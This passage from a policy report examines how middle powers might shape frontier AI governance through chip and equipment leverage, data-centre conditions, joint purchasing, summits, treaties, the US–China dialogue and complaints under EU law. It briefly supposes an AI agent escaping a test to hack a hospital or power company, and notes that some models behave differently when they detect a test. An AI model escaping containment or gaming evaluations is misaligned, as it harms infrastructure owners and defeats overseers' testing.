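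How quickly a refusal to sell would hurt depends on the product. TSMC could keep using the lithography machines it already has, so withholding new ones would mainly delay its next factories. Withholding finished chips or memory could disrupt American data centre construction within months, although chips already installed would still work.

A supplier that cut off sales would lose money first. Most of TSMC's revenue comes from American customers. In South Korea, the AI boom has been very profitable. Counterpoint Research reports that the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, grew 385 percent in a year. A government would be asking its most valuable companies to give up sales during that boom.

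### Why Washington can often counter it

ASML depends on the United States too. Its EUV technology grew out of research that the US Department of Energy funded, and its light sources come from a subsidiary in San Diego. If the Dutch government stopped sales to American customers, the US government could block exports of parts to ASML, which would then have trouble building machines for anyone.

Washington can also respond with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology or software. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer can therefore need an American licence even if it never enters the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the rule also covers some chipmaking equipment.

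An essay from the research group Forethought suggests that middle powers could secure access to American models by being willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, though it describes this as far outside what politicians would now consider. Many of those sales would also break American law. Although the foreign direct product rule cannot force a Dutch company to sell to Americans, it can stop the company from selling to other buyers, and a company that broke the rule could lose its American parts and customers.

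The United States can also respond outside the chip industry. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and the Netherlands and South Korea are American allies. Brookings expects that the United States might respond to even a cautious middle-power coalition with licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through security relationships.

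### The Dutch restrictions on ASML

The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. The US House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) credits the first Trump administration with pressing the Dutch to block those exports. The Dutch government also limited exports of some DUV machines in 2023, the year after the United States restricted its own sales to China.

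Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, justified the 2023 controls on national security grounds in a letter that techyes quotes. CSIS says that the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted their toolmakers "partly in response to U.S. pressure". Both accounts can be true, because the Dutch had security concerns of their own but the timing and target of the controls followed American policy. The controls slowed China's production of advanced chips but imposed no requirements on the American companies that train frontier models.

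Export controls on chipmaking equipment cost the Netherlands more than the United States. ASML earned 27 percent of its 2025 revenue in China, by CSIS's count, and only about 16 percent in the United States. Dutch companies also risk Chinese retaliation. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated, and the chip shortage that followed shut down Honda factories in Mexico.

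In April 2026 members of Congress proposed the MATCH Act, which would make this cooperation compulsory. Allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill covers every immersion DUV machine, a type that prints through a layer of water, while ASML now needs a licence only for the more advanced ones (van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*).

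The Dutch government has lobbied hard against the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June and warned against "cooperation by force", according to Sterling and Alper's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. On the same trip he signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export controls rather than impose them, according to *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Two days later, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Reuters, *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China*, 2026).

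Congress was expected to pass the bill in December as part of the annual defence bill, but on 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a possible delay. It is unclear whether Dutch lobbying caused it. There is no report of the Dutch government threatening to withhold machines from factories that supply American companies. Although the Netherlands has a monopoly on the world's most important chipmaking tool, its government has spent 2026 trying to keep control of its own export policy.

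### Conditions on data centres abroad

A country that hosts a data centre could make land, electricity and permits conditional on the operator agreeing to report security incidents, admit inspectors or stop running a model on request. These demands are milder than a threat to cut off chips, and a developer that needs more electricity has a reason to accept them.

The United Arab Emirates has struck the best-known bargain of this kind. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Chatham House says the country used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to gain access to advanced models and a place in the American data centre network. In exchange, it gave up the aim of full technological independence. The deal does not appear to have included any safety condition on OpenAI's models.

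Britain sought something similar through the UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, calls it perhaps the closest thing yet to a broad national agreement on AI access, but notes that it stalled. Norway already hosts data centres that run AI models for customers, and Chatham House suggests that the Nordic countries could coordinate their investments. If they also agreed on safety conditions, which they do not seem to have done, a developer could not play one country off against another.

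A host country that set conditions on data centres would risk losing investment, since a developer that disliked the terms could build elsewhere. The country could enforce a condition on a working data centre within days, but a new one takes years to negotiate and build. Even if the country enforced its condition, the developer could usually serve its customers from another country. A host would have more influence over a model's training, which is harder to interrupt and move, but most training takes place in the United States.

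Hosting data centres outside the United States does not remove American control. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Brookings says this leaves the project exposed to US jurisdiction. Forethought hopes data centres in allied countries would strengthen AI companies' position against their own government. Such data centres would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the export order applied to the company and its models wherever the computers were.

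### Joint purchasing and import terms

Countries that import AI services can also bargain over the terms. Leicht argues that middle powers should stop relying on ordinary subscriptions, whose terms a developer can easily change, and negotiate national framework agreements instead. Each agreement would cover the government's own use and set conditions for private companies' contracts.

Leicht wants these agreements to guard against a developer raising its prices, redirecting scarce computing capacity to other customers, or cutting a country off completely. Using several suppliers helps with the first two risks. For the third, Leicht suggests secure domestic data centres for national security work and an allied developer, such as Mistral, as a fallback. These measures protect a country's supply of AI without making the AI itself safer. But the same contracts could require a developer to report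 incidents or to let a buyer test a new version before it reached hospitals.

Countries would have more bargaining power if they bought AI together, and Chatham House recommends common purchasing standards for this reason. Under a more ambitious Brookings plan, Europe, Japan and South Korea would commit to buying AI from one another for power grids, hospitals, railways and similar services. That would give their companies steady revenue and eventually give governments another supplier if an American developer refused their terms.

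This would mean higher prices or weaker models for the buyers. A government could add a safety clause when it next renewed a contract, perhaps within months, but several governments would probably need years to agree on a common clause. No buyers appear to have obtained a safety measure from a frontier developer through a joint purchasing agreement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that even a very large buyer cannot always impose its terms.

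Washington may resist this kind of coordination as well. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling countries they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a buyers' group of American allies. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

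### Using supplies to stop superintelligence

The campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, both based in London, want middle powers to use economic pressure to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building AI far more capable than humans. Their proposal, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, would create a binding agreement to do this.

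Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. If an outside country pursued more dangerous research, members would together move from targeted sanctions to embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Members would accept inspections under a separate system, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, an American research institute.

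The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. The threshold is meant to keep the first signatories from facing retaliation alone. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have roughly a quarter of world GDP but only about 9 percent of the population. They could exert most of the pressure through chips, but the agreement could not take effect until India or several other populous countries joined.

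The obvious objection is that this would ruin the countries that tried it. They would lose their best chip customers and access to the strongest models, and could face American tariffs and Chinese limits on minerals. The proposal relies on members sharing the cost of retaliation, and on each new member making it more expensive to stay outside. But Washington could offer individual members exemptions or security guarantees in return for leaving. The disagreements over Pax Silica, which the EU joined in June after France initially opposed it, suggest that even a close group of allies would be difficult to hold together.

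China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* sets out three conditions for economic pressure to work: the country applying it must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have nowhere else to buy, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. ASML and TSMC clearly meet the second condition, since the United States will have no alternative to them for several years. It is doubtful that the Netherlands and Taiwan meet the first, given how much they need American technology and protection. A demand to abandon superintelligence fails the third if American leaders believe that national survival depends on building it before China does.

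ControlAI and Conjecture accept much of this last point. They warn that once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, even complete economic isolation may not stop it, so they want countries to act early. Brookings opposes using supplies as a threat because doing so would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Washington could grant a request for outside testing far more easily than a request for a halt, and the request would not need to be backed by an embargo. But no supplier country has yet made even outside testing a condition of selling chips or chipmaking machines.

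## Diplomacy: summits, treaties and agreements between governments

Governments have signed many joint statements about frontier AI since 2023, but only one international treaty on AI, and it exempts most research on systems not yet in use. The United States and China made their clearest written commitments to each other in September 2026, and no other country seems to have been involved.

Diplomats can do five jobs in AI regulation. The easiest is to convene ministers, researchers and company executives. Diplomats can also draft common terms, so that a "serious incident" means the same thing in Oslo and Singapore, and set up channels for sharing warnings. They can help rivals check each other's promises, which requires evidence or inspectors that both sides accept. The hardest job is to bind governments by treaty. So far, diplomats have done a lot of convening and drafting, have started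 on warning channels, and have barely begun on checking promises or binding treaties.

| Process | Main output | Binding? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (from 2023) | Declarations, and safety commitments by 20 companies | No | Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by March 2025 |
| G7 Hiroshima process (2023) | A code of conduct and a public questionnaire | No | 20 sets of answers in the first round |
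| Council of Europe convention (2024) | A treaty on AI and human rights | For countries that ratify it, once in force | The United States has signed but apparently not ratified |
| Network of testing institutes (2024) | Joint tests and shared methods | No | Several joint exercises |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | Scientific assessments and a yearly meeting | No | The United States voted against the panel's members |
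| US–China dialogue (2026) | Talks and a channel for incidents | No | No known use of the channel |
| Paris Call (2026) | Promises on evaluation, shutdown and alerts | No | Too recent to judge |

### The summits and the Seoul commitments

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Getting both rivals to sign was the main achievement. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

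Companies promised more at the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four joined later. The signatories included American, European, South Korean and Chinese developers. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so.

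By March 2025, the American evaluator METR had counted 12 companies with a published framework, all of them signatories of the Seoul commitments. Mistral and the three Chinese signatories were not among the 12. Anthropic and OpenAI had written their frameworks before Seoul, but Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published a first version or a draft in the days before the Paris summit. The timing is good evidence that the deadline influenced them. California, where many of the companies are based, later made such frameworks a legal duty for large developers, so something close to the voluntary promise made in Seoul became law there.

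The signatories of the Seoul commitments did not agree on anyone to judge whether they were keeping them. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, but it did not publish a report on the model's safety tests until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about such tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

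Later summits did not appoint one. The hosts renamed the series the AI Action Summit in Paris and then the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and gave more time to investment and access. The United States and Britain refused to sign the main statement in Paris.

### The G7 code, the European convention and the testing network

The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through the Hiroshima process. It recommends 11 actions, including testing before release and protecting models from theft. Since February 2025 developers have been able to answer a common questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. An OECD analysis in September 2025 covered 20 sets of answers. The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but answering is voluntary and companies describe their own conduct.

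The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, to come into force. The United States signed it under President Biden but does not appear to have ratified it. Ratification would normally require the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

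A country that ratifies still has a lot of freedom. It can choose whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or deal with them in another way. National defence is outside the treaty, and governments can exempt their national security work. The treaty also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government might argue that an AI agent breaking out of a test and into a hospital's computers fits that exception. But the treaty provides for no inspectors or fines.

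In November 2024, ten governments took a more technical approach and founded a network of AI testing institutes. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same open-weight model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results. This matters when one government relies on another's test. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

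Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the network as "not designed for political action" and the United States as a member "on paper". The paper recommends that members share information about threats and support rapid-response teams that could work across borders. Membership gives little protection. When the White House interrupted AISI's testing in September, Britain regained access by lobbying, apparently without the network's help.

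### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess evidence on non-military uses of AI but don't recommend policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can inspect a company or stop it from releasing a model.

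The American government has opposed this work. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He said they could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should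 also agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", and that AI companies had to be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines already are (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to do nearly all the work. The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote, but its resolutions do not bind states in matters like this. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

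The Barbados meeting also revealed a disagreement about the purpose of the rules. Mia Mottley, the country's prime minister, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants supported an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but they also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that have few. A framework that only restricted dangerous models would address only the first of these aims.

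### The September call and the Paris Call

A smaller group of leaders had already tried to avoid the UN's slow pace. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited Canada's Mark Carney by text message within ten minutes. Carney was discussing the same subject with President Emmanuel Macron of France, and has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms. The leaders and their aides thought the United States was reluctant to address the risks of an industry that was driving the country's growth.

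On 21 September Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published a statement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, and the statement was open to more signatures. The signatories include Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

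The signatories asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold. These requests weren't binding, but together they described a system that would do all five of diplomacy's jobs.

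Macron then brought about 50 people together on 9 November, mostly by video, to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. This time companies signed as well. Published lists of the signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Neither includes Google, Meta, xAI or the American or Chinese governments, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

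Governments and companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with non-sensitive results recorded in a standard format and kept in a public repository. They also promised to share information about serious incidents. Governments would offer whistleblowers secure channels. Developers said they would build ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The EU's AI Act may not apply to models at those stages.

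But the promise on testing is much weaker than the one in September. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed both texts, so they had asked for mandatory testing seven weeks earlier. They probably had to drop the word "mandatory" to bring in the companies, but they gained direct promises from two of the leading American developers, which the September statement lacked. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call lacks teeth, and points out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

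*Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026) also links the Paris meeting to Britain's plan to seek common standards at the G20 in 2027. That plan would involve both the United States and China, but the G20 works by consensus, so either could block a text or insist on wording as weak as that in Paris.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then let them lapse. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to reopen them, according to Chatham House, but they signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

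| 2026 | What was agreed or announced | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Reopen talks on AI safety | Press and think-tank reports |
| September, Washington | An AI dialogue, with another exchange by or in November, and a channel for AI incidents | Written statements from both governments |
| 11 November | Launch of a new dialogue | Statement by Bessent |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's account in a television interview |

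The September commitments are the firmest. Officials first discussed AI during a round of trade talks, which China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first AI dialogue under that arrangement (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published nearly the same three sentences, both versions of which are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", to hold the next exchange by or in November, and to set up a channel for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese text used "AI".

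Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be for either side to use the channel, or what each would tell the other. An agent that escaped from an American laboratory and hacked into a Chinese power company would presumably qualify, but a dangerous ability that a developer found in testing might not, even though a warning at that stage could be more useful.

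The November commitment is harder to assess. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). His account appears to be the only public source for this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how it would work. A human could be "involved" by approving each strike, or by switching on a system that then chose its own targets for a week. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower promise to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House included in its written account of the meeting.

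A second session of the dialogue was due by the end of November. Bessent's announcement on 11 November, reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), suggests work had begun, but neither government appears to have published results. Meanwhile, the United States introduced new curbs on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists among the threats to the improved relationship.

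No public evidence shows that a third country helped to arrange or draft any of this. President Vladimir Putin of Russia joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting in China in November, but Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports agreements on energy and nuclear risks. Støre and Stubb published their call for AI to stay "under human control", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), three days before Xi met Trump at the White House. The similar wording is weak evidence of their influence, because Chinese diplomats had used that phrase since 2023.

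Other countries could still be useful as hosts. Switzerland provided the venue for the 2024 talks, and Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore and Britain prepare private channels in case the official ones stall. Other countries might also contribute to the substance of the talks. Gilad Abiri's article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The EU has written detailed rules on that question, and Britain has more than two years' experience of running pre-release tests.

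### Whether a middle power could check the rivals' promises

Some scholars think that middle powers with strong technical skills could do much more than host talks, by checking for each superpower whether the other was keeping its commitments. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) makes the fullest case for this, using South Korea, Singapore and India as examples. The argument depends on four premises.

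1. *The rivals cannot check each other.* This is clearly true at present. Neither government would let the other's inspectors into its leading laboratories, because they could steal what they came to inspect.

2. *Looking inside a model would not settle the question anyway.* Tran argues that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal why it behaves as it does. Trust therefore has to come from procedures, such as audits and certificates. Tran compares this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs on the evidence of trials without fully understanding how every drug works.

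3. *Some middle powers have both the skill and the connections.* They trade with both sides, take part in both sides' standards work, and can run serious tests.

4. *Both rivals would accept the result.* Without this, a certificate from Singapore would be only another opinion.

The third and fourth premises are in tension. The countries with the most testing skill tend to be American allies, whose reports Beijing has reason to doubt. South Korea hosts American troops, and India has a disputed border with China. Singapore is probably the best placed of Tran's three cases, but it is small. Tran also describes how such states gain influence by delaying commitments and keeping their intentions ambiguous, which may help them in bargaining but poorly suits a referee.

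Access is a bigger problem. If even AISI, which works for a close American ally, can lose early access to models, a tester that also reported to Beijing would have much more trouble getting it. The comparison with medicine is also limited, because a developer can retrain a model the day after a test, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

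In 1976 Sweden persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of scientists to work on detecting underground nuclear tests. Their methods later became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. Swedish scientists could collect evidence without anyone's permission because the shock waves from an explosion cross borders. Training an AI model leaves much less to detect from abroad. Satellites can reveal the size of a data centre and its cooling, but not what its computers are doing.

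A third country can test models that are already public without asking permission. Singapore could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and check Moonshot's claim that it is no better at hacking than the best existing models, or buy access to an American model and run the same test. Testing both Chinese and American models well would build the reputation that a verifier needs. But verification also requires a promise precise enough to check, and the United States and China have so far promised each other little more than talks.

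### Ireland and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries without a powerful technology have helped write the rules for it before. Ireland had no nuclear weapons when its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed in 1958 that the UN act to stop their spread. So many countries abstained that he withdrew his draft. He proposed new versions, and on 4 December 1961 the General Assembly adopted one unanimously. It called for a treaty under which nuclear states would not hand over nuclear weapons or the knowledge to make them, and other states would not make or acquire such weapons.

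Those two promises became the first two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Ireland was the first country to sign it. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

A small country can propose a good treaty text and keep promoting it until the great powers want it. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of the final Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves, because each wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, above all West Germany. The treaty put the heaviest duties on states without the weapons. The nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and non-nuclear states have complained ever since that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise.

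An AI agreement could follow the same pattern as the nuclear treaty, because the United States and China both have reason to keep the most dangerous hacking and biological abilities from criminals and terrorists. Both have already moved towards export controls on AI with such abilities. But middle powers might be denied these abilities too. Most governments outside the United States could not use Mythos in April, and such an agreement could make that kind of exclusion permanent.

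Enforcement would also be harder. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to produce. Inspectors might be able to monitor AI training, because advanced chips are also scarce and large data centres are difficult to hide. But anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it. Timing is also a problem, since Aiken's idea took 12 years to become law and open-weight models trail the frontier by less than a year.

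### The landmine ban

The campaign against anti-personnel landmines moved faster and went ahead without the United States. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. He avoided the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could block a decision. Norway hosted the final negotiations in September 1997. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, and left when the others refused. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty.

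The United States, Russia and China have never joined the Ottawa landmine treaty. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and for many years American conduct was close to what the treaty requires. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991 and stopped producing them in 1997. It had suspended exports in 1992, before negotiations on the treaty began, so the treaty does not explain all of this restraint. The restraint also proved reversible. In 2024 the Biden administration agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and over the next two years Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty because they feared Russia.

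Canada and Norway are also among the leaders of the current effort on AI, and some of the method could work again. They can choose a forum where no single country has a veto, set a date, and refuse to weaken the text to keep a great power in the negotiations. The Paris Call weakened its text on testing, although it did so to win over companies rather than a great power.

The great powers have much more at stake in AI than they had in landmines. American generals could manage without most of their landmines, but the American government treats leadership in AI as vital to its economy and security. The landmine treaty also worked because its members had mines of their own to give up, whereas the countries that signed the September call have no frontier models to renounce. They could instead refuse to let companies sell a frontier model in their markets until an independent body had tested it,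 but none of them appears to have passed such a law since September. The EU comes closest, but its AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models.

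## What citizens and campaign groups outside the United States can do

People outside the United States have had more success against American AI companies with privacy complaints than with campaigns about catastrophic risk. Privacy cases have changed or delayed a few products in Europe. The campaigns have won signatures, debates and draft bills, but no country appears to have passed a law because of them.

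### Complaints under the AI Act

The AI Office has three channels for reporting violations of the AI Act.

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaints | Anyone | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build on another company's model | The model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
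| Whistleblowing | People who work with providers of models or systems | Any violation of the Act by those providers | Yes |

Ordinary citizens cannot formally complain about breaches of the duties that matter most for frontier models, which are in Articles 53 to 55 of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* tells the public not to use the form for those articles. A ChatGPT user in Lyon could report that the chatbot manipulates people in a way the Act bans, because the AI Office supervises products whose provider also made the underlying model. But only an insider or a company that builds on the model could complain that OpenAI had assessed the model's risks badly.

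A person can complain in any official EU language by giving contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description. The AI Office replies with a reference number and, with the person's consent, may pass the case to a national authority. National authorities are also responsible for most other AI systems, but many were slow to prepare. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission whom to contact.

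Insiders have a better channel in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which lets them send documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. This protection will probably help people employed in Europe most, while an engineer in San Francisco would have to rely mainly on American law, such as the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53. Britain offers less, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee includes whistleblower protection and redress for victims among the ten gaps it identifies.

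The AI Office does not appear to have announced any case that began with one of these reports. Its known requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents followed the companies' own disclosures.

### Privacy complaints against OpenAI and Meta

Individuals have a stronger position under the GDPR. Anyone in the EU can complain free of charge to a national data protection regulator, and can go to court if the regulator does not update them on the complaint within three months.

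Italy's regulator, the Garante, got the fastest result against a frontier developer, and it acted on its own initiative. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The company restored the service after adding an age check in Italy and a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data for training. That same week it gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training, but its technology chief, Mira Murati, told Reuters that the ban had not prompted this. There is no proof that the order changed ChatGPT outside Europe.

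On 18 March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the Garante's later fine against OpenAI. The Garante had announced the €15 million penalty in December 2024, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that the judge relied almost entirely on one procedural point. She found that Italy had no right to judge the company, but did not clear it of breaking the law.

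Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main European office normally leads cross-border cases, so a foreign company can partly choose its regulator by choosing where to put that office. OpenAI had no such office when the Garante began its investigation, but it had one in Dublin by the time of the fine. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled fine as the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe, so no such action is now in force.

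The privacy group noyb, based in Vienna, files complaints on behalf of individuals. In April 2024 it filed one saying that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct the error. In March 2025 it filed another on behalf of a Norwegian man who ChatGPT had falsely said had murdered two of his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model. No final decision on either complaint appears to be public.

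noyb had more effect on Meta. In June 2024 it filed complaints in 11 European countries against the company's plan to train AI on people's Facebook and Instagram posts. Within days, and at the request of the Irish regulator, Meta paused the plan in Europe. The regulator was already in talks with the company, so noyb cannot claim all the credit. Meta began the training about a year later, after giving users notice and a simpler way to object. People outside Europe got neither the pause nor the new form. This fits GovAI's finding that data protection law has caused most of the late releases in Europe.

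### Copyright suits

A songwriter or publisher can sue an AI company in the country where the infringement took place, and a collecting society can do this for its members. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly for GEMA. The judges found infringement both in the model and in its answers, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. They ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement, disclose information and pay damages, in an amount to be decided later.

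The ruling was not final. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI said the ruling concerned "a limited set of lyrics" and did not affect its millions of German users. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges mentioned a Hungarian case, then pending before the EU's Court of Justice, which could settle some of the same questions for the whole EU.

OpenAI does not appear to have changed a model anywhere because of the case. It could use a filter to stop ChatGPT from quoting the lyrics, and could apply it only in Germany. Removing the copies the judges found inside the model would be harder and would affect every country where the model is used. But according to JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, the company would probably have to accept a licence if the ruling stands. OpenAI would then pay and leave the model as it is.

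A British case decided a week earlier shows how much depends on where training takes place. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, but dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The judge then rejected the argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, which is nearly the opposite of the Munich court's decision. Authors outside the United States may therefore have to sue in American courts over the training itself.

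### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI began contacting British politicians in December 2024. By May 2026 it had 125 signatures on a statement that calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and identifies superintelligence as a threat to national security. These figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, whose co-writers disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

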